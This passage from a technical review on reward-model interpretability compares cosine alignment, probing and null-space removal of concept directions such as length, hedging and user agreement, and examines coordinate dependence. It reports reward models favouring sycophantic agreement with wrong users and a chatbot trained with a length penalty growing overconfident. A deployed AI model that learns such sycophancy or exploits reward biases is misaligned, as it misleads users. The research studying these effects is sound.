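Nadaf's library replaces this with the plain average, in which every coefficient is 1/19, or about 0.053. The real coefficients can be very different. The model card, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, includes an example prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful", for which the three coefficients largest in magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following. The verbosity coefficient is negative because Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from the other ratings. Nadaf acknowledges that no single vector can replace the gate, and the library can also return the 19 vectors separately, but the table uses only the average.

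Averaging can produce low cosines by itself. If 19 vectors of equal length are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√19, or 0.23, with their average. A concept direction identical to ArmoRM's honesty vector would then have an alignment of 0.23, even on prompts where honesty determined the score.

An independent audit of ArmoRM suggests that this assumption is roughly correct. It found that the 19 weight vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, yet some of the ratings they produce are highly correlated. Across 1,600 answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf preference dataset, the rank correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.86 between safety and honesty, and 25 of the 171 pairs of ratings had correlations above 0.7. The angles between the weight vectors explained only 28 percent of the variation in these correlations, probably because the answers'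 activations vary along directions that affect many ratings at once. So a small cosine between two of ArmoRM's vectors does not mean that they reward different answers.

The correlations also make it hard to say what any one rating measures. On 200 pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness but little else, the helpfulness rating picked the more helpful answer 67 percent of the time and the safety rating 71 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but the helpfulness rating should have been clearly ahead. The verbosity rating did much better, picking the wordier answer in 95 percent of the pairs chosen to differ in verbosity.

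The slopes in the table confirm that the average is a poor substitute. Helpfulness and agreement align with it to a similar degree (0.080 and 0.074), but the slope for helpfulness is more than twice as large. With a fixed linear head, the two slopes should have been close, as they are for concepts with similar alignments on Skywork.

The slopes are also hard to compare directly, because the two models' reward units differ about a hundredfold. This difference accounts for much of the contrast in slopes. The helpfulness slope is 107 times as large on Skywork as on ArmoRM, but dividing each slope by the model's average margin on helpfulness pairs (6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM) gives 0.13 and 0.10. The same calculation for agreement leaves a gap of nearly four to one, so the models may well differ, though by far less than their raw slopes do.

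A fairer comparison would take the gate's coefficients for many prompts, compute w(x) for each, and report the range of alignments.

### MRMBench: are the properties there at all?

The cosine view assumes that the final activation represents properties such as helpfulness linearly. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025; presented at AAAI 2026) tested this in *Probing Preference Representations* with MRMBench, a benchmark covering six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property, they froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on the last token's final-layer activation, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers already rated for that property, then tested it on about 1,000 others. The easy version of the benchmark has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

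| Model | Easy, average accuracy (%) | Hard, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat model) | 75.2 | 62.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.2 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (chat model) | 71.8 | 59.1 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 76.4 | 64.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.6 | 64.0 |

Skywork and ArmoRM each score about 4 to 5 points higher than the chat models they are based on. ArmoRM is less than 3 points behind Skywork, so its low alignments in Nadaf's table probably don't mean that its activations lack such properties. Huo and colleagues also tried earlier layers in two other reward models and found that the final layer was consistently the most accurate. This supports the cosine view, because the head takes its input from that layer.

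The averages on the easy version are misleadingly high. In the training data for complexity, 87 percent of answers belong to the class "basic", so a classifier can do well by almost always choosing it. Eleven reward models have exactly the same accuracy on complexity, 90.9 percent, probably because their classifiers did this.

Huo and colleagues then tested whether these accuracies predict how much a language model improves when trained with the reward model. They trained ten reward models, one for each combination of two Llama models and five amounts of preference data (50,000 to 400,000 pairs). They then used each reward model to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each property, they compared the reward model's accuracy on the hard version with how often the language model's answers after PPO beat its answers before. The correlation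 was above 0.8 for all six properties. For overall quality it was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that test whether a reward model ranks pairs correctly.

This is the best evidence that activations can predict something about later training. However, the ten reward models differ only in size and amount of data, and increasing either probably improves everything at once. A reward model that is better at everything would have higher accuracy on verbosity and also produce a better chatbot, even if the two had no specific connection. Showing that the classifiers predict particular traits would require reward models that are good at some properties and bad at others.

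In another experiment, Huo and colleagues averaged the activations of answers with the same label and measured how far each new answer was from the nearest average. During PPO they discarded answers that were far from every average, because they considered the reward less trustworthy there. The resulting model won 62.5 percent of comparisons, against about 57 percent with ordinary PPO and 54 percent when they discarded the same number of answers at random. Averages of labelled activations, which are also used to compute a difference in means, can thus be useful in training. But these distances, like the classifiers' outputs, are computed without the reward head.

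A classifier can find a property in the activations even if the head ignores it. For example, FsfairX, also in the table, is the older reward model whose frozen layers ArmoRM reuses, so the two have the same activations and differ only in what comes after them. They have identical accuracies for all six properties on the hard version of MRMBench, but Wang and colleagues report RewardBench scores of 89.0 for ArmoRM and 83.6 for FsfairX. MRMBench supports the assumption that these properties are available to the head in linear form, but it can't distinguish between two models whose heads reward different things.

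## The case for testing a direction by removing it

Researchers can test whether the score depends on a property, and not just whether the activations contain it, by removing the property's direction and scoring the answers again. On this view, a direction should be called "length" only if removing it eliminates any advantage or penalty that long answers had because of their length, while correct answers still score higher than wrong ones.

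Fein and colleagues ran such tests on five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and build on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, also builds on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is a 2023 OpenAssistant model that builds on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model.

### Null-space projection

To remove a direction p of length 1 from an activation h, one subtracts the component of h along p. With several directions p_1, …, p_K, the formula is

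h_null = h − α Σ (p_k·h) p_k.

The strength α is normally 1, which removes the components completely. A strength of 0.5 removes half of each component, and 1.5 reverses each component's sign and halves its size.

The formula works only if the directions are at right angles, since otherwise it subtracts their shared part more than once. Take p_1 = (1, 0, 0), p_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (1, 0, 0). Removing both directions should leave nothing, but the formula gives (−0.36, −0.48, 0). Fein and colleagues therefore apply the Gram-Schmidt procedure first. It subtracts p_2's component along p_1, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and rescales the result to (0, 1, 0). With this new p_2, the formula gives zero.

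If h is the vector that enters the reward head, removing one direction changes the score to

w_r·h_null + b = (w_r − α(w_r·p) p)·h + b.

Projecting the activation is thus the same operation as editing the head. With α = 1 it is exactly the edit that Nadaf proposed but had not tried. The reward margin of a pair changes by

−α (w_r·p) × p·(h_chosen − h_rejected).

The first factor, w_r·p, is the reward alignment times the length of the head. The second factor is how much the two answers differ along p, which the cosine doesn't measure. A direction can therefore align well with the head but have little influence on rankings if real answers hardly vary along it.

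In the toy model, removing the direction completely left one pair tied and another in the wrong order. Removing half of it kept all three pairs in the right order, with margins of 0.6, 1.1 and 0.1.

### Length and hedging with the content held fixed

For the length direction, Fein and colleagues used grade-school maths problems from the dataset GSM8K. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. The direction is the difference in means between the long and short correct solutions. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer rewrite.

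The hedging pairs differ only in whether the answer opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The test measures how much less often a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer contains the hedge. The last column of the table gives this drop, averaged over four question-answering datasets. Each cell shows the value before and after removing the direction.

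| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer (%) | Accuracy, long correct answer (%) | Cost of hedging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

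DeBERTa was only picking the longer text, which made it seem good at maths when the correct solution was long. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often prefer a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models' developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to prevent a preference for length. Removing the direction narrows the gap between long and short solutions in all five models, though Skywork-Llama-8B keeps most of its gap.

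Simple arithmetic guarantees part of these results, so they are less impressive than they look. Since p points along the average difference δ̄, projecting p out reduces δ̄ to zero, and with it the average margin w_r·δ̄ on the pairs used for extraction. This happens for any set of pairs, even if the responses in each pair differ in five properties at once. The average margin on new pairs written from the same template should also be close to zero. The drop in the penalty for hedging shows that the direction carries over to new questions, but the penalty would have dropped in the same way if the direction stood for "begins with a subordinate remark".

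The hedging experiment also produced a result that the arithmetic does not guarantee. Fein and colleagues compared the direct and hedged versions of each correct answer, separately for questions that the reward model ranked correctly and questions that it got wrong. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct version about 99 percent of the time in both groups. After removal, it preferred the direct version on 65 percent of the questions it ranked correctly and 34 percent of those it got wrong. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the models favoured directness on questions they ranked correctly in all 20, and favoured hedging on questions they got wrong in 18. The blanket penalty on hedging had apparently hidden a more sensible preference for hedging on the questions a model gets wrong.

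### Choosing the strength

A related experiment shows that complete removal can also destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should score the high-confidence version highest mainly on questions where it also ranks the correct answer first. They measured calibration with a rank correlation, then removed the directions for the three confidence levels to different degrees.

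| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Removing the confidence direction completely more than doubled calibration in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in both Llama-based models. Removing it at half strength improved calibration in AllenAI-Llama-8B, while the change in Skywork-Llama-8B was within the margin of error. Fein and colleagues explain that the Llama-based models were already fairly well calibrated, so their confidence directions carried information about correctness.

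This is a plausible explanation, but it makes the test less strict. If researchers choose α after seeing the results, almost any direction can pass at some strength, so a fair test would fix α on separate data. A strict test matters because the same recipe found a mostly spurious preference in one model and a partly useful one in another, and the extraction did not show which was which.

### Texts unlike the extraction pairs

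Better evidence comes from texts that were not written to demonstrate length or hedging. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent when Fein and colleagues removed the length direction. It fell by the same amount when they removed the directions for length, hedging and answer position together. The changes pass a statistical test for "no worse than before", but the test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points when they removed the length direction.

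Removing the length direction also affected rewards on these new texts. In DeBERTa, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, although the direction came only from maths solutions. In the four newer models, the correlation was already positive, between 0.27 and 0.47, and it rose slightly in each. Only the rise in AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.369 to 0.441, was clearly significant. Fein and colleagues had predicted a rise, because these models penalise long maths solutions and removing the penalty should raise the rewards of long answers. The prediction held, but removal made these models slightly worse for anyone who wants rewards to be independent of length.

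Removing the hedging direction changed which of two RewardBench 2 answers scored higher in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of each answer in these pairs from 1 to 10, without being told which one the reward model preferred before or after removal. The answers preferred after removal averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those preferred before. The direction therefore seems related to hedging outside its template, though the difference is small.

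The hedging direction also represents much more than hedging. In one of the Skywork models, removing it reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected rewards on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2. By the margin formula, about three quarters of the gap lay along this direction, which was extracted from a single stock phrase. Hedging can hardly account for that much of the difference between good and bad answers on a general benchmark. Removing the direction barely changed accuracy, presumably because the rest of the activation ranks most answers in the same order. A direction can therefore pass a removal test based on accuracy even if its name describes only a small part of what it represents.

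Fein and colleagues also tested removal in best-of-N selection, where a chatbot writes many answers to a prompt (64 in this test) and the reward model picks one. On new GSM8K questions, removing length reduced the average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question from 0.076 to 0.007, ignoring signs. The share of correct picks rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. On the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, a judge that adjusts for length preferred the picks made after removal for four of the five models. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, those picks won only 46.2 percent of comparisons.

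### Is one direction enough?

Even if removing a direction changes the scores as predicted, the activations may represent the same property along other directions too. Fein and colleagues checked for this with iterative null-space projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell two groups of activations apart, such as those of long and short answers.
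2. Remove the classifier's direction from all the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left.

If the second classifier does no better than chance, a single direction held all the linear information about the property. Fein and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random member of the first group above a random member of the second. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance performance.

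Removing one direction lowered the AUC for length in AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.996 to 0.509. For hedging, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.56 in all five models. But for length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so this model seems to encode length in several directions.

The method is a limited check on the removal experiments because it removes a logistic regression direction, which can point well away from the difference in means that Fein and colleagues removed when they changed the rewards. Also, a property that one direction captures can still affect the score in ways that are hard to remove. For example, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B favours some positions in a multiple-choice list over others. Removing one direction lowered its AUC for position from 0.889 to 0.511, so one direction appeared to be enough to capture position. But removing the position directions hardly changed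 the bias on GSM8K, where the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 points.

### Agreement, where removal fails

To study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, Fein and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to each question. The positive answer in each pair was the one that agreed with the user. All five models showed the bias. On questions they ranked correctly without a suggestion, they ranked a wrong answer above the correct one in 24 to 63 percent of cases when the user suggested it.

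Removing the agreement direction did not stop the models from accepting wrong suggestions, and it made them accept fewer correct ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions in 52 percent of cases before removal and 50 percent after, averaged over the four datasets. On questions it got wrong by itself, its acceptance of the user's correct suggestion fell from 82 to 28 percent. Skywork-Qwen-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 26 to 18 percent, but its acceptance of correct ones also fell, from 44 to 26 percent.

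Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, but its AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77. So these models have a direction for agreement but no good direction for unwarranted agreement. This suggests why Nadaf's agreement direction could not show whether the older Skywork model rewards substance or flattery, and why removing agreement from the head would be a bad idea.

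### Attribution and patching

Another argument for removal concerns the parts of a model rather than its concept directions. Attribution multiplies the output of each attention or MLP sublayer by w_r to get its contribution to the reward. Activation patching takes a sublayer's output from the run on the rejected answer, inserts it into the run on the chosen answer and measures how far the reward moves. Nadaf applied both methods to all 64 sublayers of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, and compared how they ranked the sublayers by size of effect.

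| Type of pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

The correlations between attribution and patching effects were not strongly positive, so attribution did not reliably predict the effects of patching. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, with 5.6 reward units for the last, but patching had its largest effects in the first layers, led by the first MLP with 30.3. Nadaf concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but can't replace an intervention as evidence for a causal claim.

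The experiment used only one answer pair for each type. Nadaf's p-values (0.0002 for helpfulness on Skywork) treat the 64 sublayers as the sample, so they are weak evidence that another pair would give the same result. A patching effect of 30.3 is almost five times Skywork's average margin on helpfulness pairs, which suggests that inserting early-layer outputs from a different text completely disrupted the model's processing of the answer. Nadaf attributes the small effects of the late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate for the change, but no layer comes after the last MLP to compensate. That MLP may contribute about the same amount to both answers.

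For concept directions at the final layer, attribution and intervention agree. Only the linear head comes after that layer, so the effect of removing a direction can be computed exactly from w_r·p and the stored activations. Nadaf's result is a reason for caution with sublayers and with directions from earlier layers. At the final layer, the advantage of removal over the cosine is that it accounts for how much real answers vary along the direction.

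### When removing one bias strengthens another

Developers remove a bias from a reward model to train a better chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that the chatbot may then exploit a different bias. Lamparth and Fein, who raise this objection, also led the removal experiments.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, and used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. From each reward they subtracted λ × (number of tokens)/100, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and they repeated each setting with four random seeds. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the chatbot changed as follows:

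| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for correct against incorrect answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the chatbot more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that hedging takes words, so penalizing length also penalizes hedging. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

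Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no benchmark of fixed answers can rule out such an outcome. A simplified version of their construction has three features of an answer: length, confidence and accuracy. The learned reward is their sum, but only accuracy is worth having. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original chatbot. If the features of that chatbot's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, training with reward weights w shifts their averages by Σw/β. Removing length from the reward changes w from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), and compared with training on the unedited reward,

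change in average confidence = −cov(length, confidence)/β,

change in average accuracy = −cov(length, accuracy)/β.

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative and removal raises confidence, as it did in the experiment. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, removal lowers accuracy. Both covariances describe answers written by the chatbot to be trained. A benchmark contains other answers, so we can't tell from its results whether removal will help or harm that chatbot.

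Benchmarks that only count correct rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Dividing all rewards by four changes no ranking, but it has the same effect on training as multiplying β by four. So the Skywork model whose average gap shrank from 20.2 to 5.2 would probably train a chatbot quite differently, even though its benchmark accuracy stayed the same.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers use the edited reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different chatbots, and then report changes in length, confidence, sycophancy, correctness and the scale of the rewards. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. The survey includes the study by Fein and colleagues, whose best-of-N tests measured length and answer quality but not confidence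 or sycophancy.

### What defenders of removal can answer

The GRPO experiment used a length penalty rather than a null-space projection. At λ = 8, the penalty subtracts 0.08 reward units per token, whether or not length affected the reward model's score, while a projection removes only the reward that the head already assigns to the direction. The experiment shows that fixing one bias can strengthen another, but not how often projections do this.

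Chatbots trained on an edited head also provide some evidence. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use the projection formula with a different direction, the covariance between the activations and a learned detector for an attribute such as length or confidence. To avoid choosing the strength α after the fact, they set it on held-out preference pairs, taking the value that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. For each new dataset, the method selects which edits to apply without using the preference labels.

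Combining several edits raised average accuracy over five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 on a set of human comparisons where style and preference conflict, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. All three benchmarks target superficial biases, so gains there are easier to get than on a general test. Liu, Miao and colleagues then used one edited model, based on Mistral-7B, to train two chatbots with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the judge, rated these chatbots less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained with the original model, and similar in quality. This is close to the experiment Nadaf called for, and the result is encouraging. But the judge rated only quality, wordiness and sycophancy, so it could have missed a rise in confidence like the one Lamparth and colleagues found.

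Defenders can also argue that a direction may be correctly named even if removing it is not useful. If removing a length direction takes away a reward model's preference for long answers, the name may be right even if a chatbot trained on the edited model becomes overconfident. The overconfidence would then be an objection to using the edit as a remedy, but removal could still be a valid test for identifying directions. This defence is weaker for the hedging direction, which accounted for most of the reward gap on a general benchmark before anyone trained a chatbot.

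Some researchers who favour removal think that directions in the raw activations are the wrong thing to remove. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, argue that directly suppressing activations harms a reward model because its representations of style and substance are entangled. They instead use a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into sparse features and suppress those that respond consistently to style. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points while preserving overall performance.

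## The case against comparing directions in raw coordinates

The cosine view and the removal view both rely on lengths and angles. The cosine divides by the lengths of two vectors, and null-space projection splits an activation into a part along a direction and a part at right angles to it. Researchers usually measure lengths and angles in raw coordinates, the numbers the model stores (4,096 per activation in Skywork). Several papers from 2026 argue that these numbers are partly arbitrary, because one can rewrite a model to change lengths and angles without changing any reward. If so, an alignment of 0.34 depends on how the model stores its activations as well as on what it rewards.

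### The same rewards in different coordinates

Suppose we replace every activation h by Gh, where G is an invertible matrix, and replace the reward head w_r by G^(−T) w_r. (G^(−T) is the inverse of G with its rows and columns swapped.) The two changes cancel:

(G^(−T) w_r)·(Gh) = w_r·(G^(−1) G h) = w_r·h.

Every reward, margin and ranking stays the same. A concept direction is an average of activation differences, so multiplying the activations by G changes it from v to Gv. Its dot product with the head stays the same, but the lengths of the direction and the head change, and so does the cosine between them.

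Activation differences behave like the quantities on a shopping list, and the reward head behaves like the prices. If we count flour in units of 100 grams instead of kilograms, the quantity goes up tenfold and the price per unit falls to a tenth. The bill, which is the dot product of quantities and prices, stays the same. The angle between the list of quantities and the list of prices changes with the unit, so we wouldn't expect that angle to mean anything.

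The matrix G = diag(10, 1) multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. For a concept direction (1, 0) and a reward head (1, 1), the dot product is 1 and the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the new coordinates, the direction is (10, 0) and the head is (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 1, but their cosine is about 0.10.

Even the dot product of two concept directions depends on the coordinates, because both directions change in the same way. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. The same G turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. That happens to be the cosine that Eldagla and colleagues measured between their safety and values directions.

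A change of coordinates cannot make a positive alignment negative, because v·w_r is fixed, but it can give the alignment any size above 0, up to and including 1. It therefore could not undo Nadaf's puzzling result that hedging and confidence both align positively with Skywork's head, as long as each direction and the head belong to the same point in the computation. Between two concept directions, even the sign can change. Unless they are parallel, a suitable G can give them any cosine between −1 and 1.

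Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, a physics term for a choice of description that affects nothing measurable. Cain tested it on two small image classifiers by multiplying the last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and building the inverse into the output layer. All predictions stayed the same. The cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average in a network trained on handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in one trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In both, about 8 of each image's 10 nearest neighbours remained among the nearest 10. These changes are moderate, but a more extreme matrix would have produced larger ones.

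Hong (2026) proves the equivalent result for language models in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*. Multiplying the final vector by G and the vocabulary matrix by G's inverse leaves the probability of every token unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues avoid interpreting the individual columns of their fitted reward basis for a similar reason, since a column's cosine with a concept could take any value without changing any prediction.

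Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that an activation difference and a readout are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. They prove that no rule for converting one into the other works in all coordinates. Converting between them requires a choice of metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary cosine assumes the simplest metric, in which every coordinate counts equally.

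### Slopes and removals change too

Like the cosine, the dose-response slope depends on the coordinates, even though it comes from running the model, because the dose is a multiple of a vector of length 1 and length changes with the coordinates. In the first example, the slope is 1 before the change. Afterwards, we rescale the direction (10, 0) to (1, 0), and its dot product with the new head (0.1, 1) gives a slope of 0.1.

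Removal depends on the metric even more directly, because the formula h − (p·h)p uses p both as a readout, to measure how much to remove, and as the activation difference to subtract. Let the head again be (1, 1). Removing the direction (1, 1) from the activation h = (0, 1) subtracts (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (−0.5, 0.5), so the reward falls from 1 to 0. After the change of coordinates, which leaves all rewards the same, the direction is (10, 1), the activation is still (0, 1) and the head is (0.1, 1). The formula now subtracts only about (0.099, 0.010), and the reward falls from 1 to 0.98.

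The only effect that holds in all coordinates is that the average margin on the extraction pairs falls to zero, which arithmetic guarantees. Effects on other texts, such as those Fein and colleagues measured on RewardBench 2, are better evidence, but they could change with the coordinates.

Fitted readouts can also depend on the coordinates. A difference in means, used as a probe, scores an answer by v·h, which again treats an activation difference as a readout. With v = (1, 1), the score is h_1 + h_2, but in the new coordinates it becomes 100h_1 + h_2, which can rank answers differently. Logistic regression without a penalty gives the same scores in any coordinates. With the usual penalty on |w|², the scores stay the same only under coordinate changes that preserve lengths, as Yao and colleagues point out.

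### A metric from the vocabulary

The best-known attempt to find a justified metric for the cosine is by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from the same freedom of coordinates. A language model's training depends only on token probabilities, which come from dot products between the final activation and each token's row of the vocabulary matrix. Training therefore doesn't determine how to measure the angle between two rows.

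Park and colleagues add a principle: two concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. Language and gender are an example, since all four combinations exist in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They call an inner product with this property causal. To find one without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says little about its value on the other. Learning that a word is French hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a formula for the inner product of two vocabulary directions a and b:

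⟨a, b⟩ = a·(C⁻¹ b),

where C is the covariance matrix of the rows of the vocabulary matrix. The metric changes along with the coordinates, so the angles stay the same. For an activation difference v and a readout w, the matching cosine is

v·w / (√(v·Cv) × √(w·C⁻¹w)).

In the first example, suppose C is the identity matrix, so that this cosine starts at 0.71, like the ordinary one. Changing the coordinates turns C into diag(0.01, 1). The two square roots are still 1 and √2, and the cosine is still 0.71.

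Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using word pairs for 27 concepts. Most concept directions were nearly at right angles to each other under the new inner product, but those for related concepts, such as the verb forms, were not. They also used the inner product to convert vocabulary directions into activation differences. Adding the converted male-to-female direction to an activation made "queen" more likely relative to "king", without changing the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

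However, the metric is not unique, because the principle leaves d numbers free, one for each dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no reason to prefer other values. The right angles may also be weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. This objection applies less to the tests in which directions changed specific outputs.

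The method needs an invertible covariance matrix, which a reward model's output weights can't provide. In place of a vocabulary matrix with tens of thousands of rows, a reward model has a single row, w_r. The covariance matrix of a single vector is zero, so it has no inverse. ArmoRM has 19 weight vectors, but they vary in at most 18 of 4,096 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse either.

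One possible substitute is the vocabulary matrix of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model from which Skywork started, but it corresponds to the activations before reward training and describes which words could come next rather than how good a finished answer is. The more common substitute is the covariance of the activations, which gives a whitened cosine. Cain treats whitening as one choice of coordinates among many, and whitening also depends on the answers used to estimate the covariance.

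### Which changes a real transformer allows

The strongest reply to the argument is that a trained transformer allows much less freedom in the choice of coordinates than the argument requires. If G is a rotation Q, its inverse transpose is Q itself, so concept directions and the head rotate together and every cosine stays the same. The argument works only if G stretches some directions more than others, but because of the normalisation inside the model, such a G would change what the model computes.

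Every attention and MLP sublayer in a Llama model starts with RMSNorm. Without the gains and the small constant ε, RMSNorm computes √d · h/|h|. If we replace h by Gh, the result is √d · Gh/|Gh|. For the next weight matrix to undo the change, the ratio |Gh|/|h| must be the same for every activation, because a fixed matrix can't correct each activation by a different amount. Only rotations (including reflections), with or without uniform scaling, have this property. With G = diag(10, 1), the vector (1, 0) becomes ten times as long and (0, 1) doesn't change, so the sublayers would receive different inputs and the rewards would change.

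RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, and a rotation mixes those coordinates, so we first absorb each set of gains into the weight matrix that follows it. This leaves the model's output unchanged. We can then rotate the residual stream or, apart from the effect of ε, scale it uniformly without changing the output, provided we adjust the weights to match. Both operations preserve cosines.

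Other parts of the network are less constrained than the residual stream, where researchers extract concept directions. Attention compares a query vector with a key vector by their dot product. Yao and colleagues show that stretching the queries and compressing the keys to match leaves the output unchanged, so cosines between keys depend on an arbitrary choice. This change doesn't affect the residual stream.

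Stretching is still possible in one place that matters for reward models, after the final normalisation. The activation there is z = g ⊙ h/s, where g is the list of gains and s is the typical coordinate size, and the reward is w_r·z + b. If we multiply one gain by 10 and divide the matching coordinate of w_r by 10, we get a valid Llama reward model with the same rewards. This is the same kind of change as in the worked examples.

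In the earlier toy model, with gains (2, 1, 1) and head (1, 1, 0), the concept direction had a cosine of 0.89 with the reward vector before the normalisation and 0.71 after it. Moving the gains into the head makes the gains (1, 1, 1) and the head (2, 1, 0). This changes no reward and leaves the cosine before the normalisation at 0.89, but it raises the cosine after the normalisation from 0.71 to 0.89. The 0.71 therefore depended on how the model's weights were split between gains and head.

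Researchers can avoid this problem by using h/s, the activation after division by s but before multiplication by the gains, and comparing it with g ⊙ w_r. The reward is exactly linear in h/s, and moving scale between the gains and the head does not change the cosine. Dividing stored values of z by the gains gives h/s, which takes almost no computation.

Nadaf compares directions taken from h with w_r alone, without the gains. This mixes two sets of coordinates, so rescaling the gains and adjusting the head to compensate could change even the sign of an alignment. The published slopes suggest that the mismatch made little difference on Skywork. Nadaf measured them by running the whole model, gains included, and for all six concepts the slope is between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment. These ratios would have varied more if the gains had amplified some of the six directions more than others.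 However, the six directions may have a lot in common, in which case the ratios are not six independent checks.

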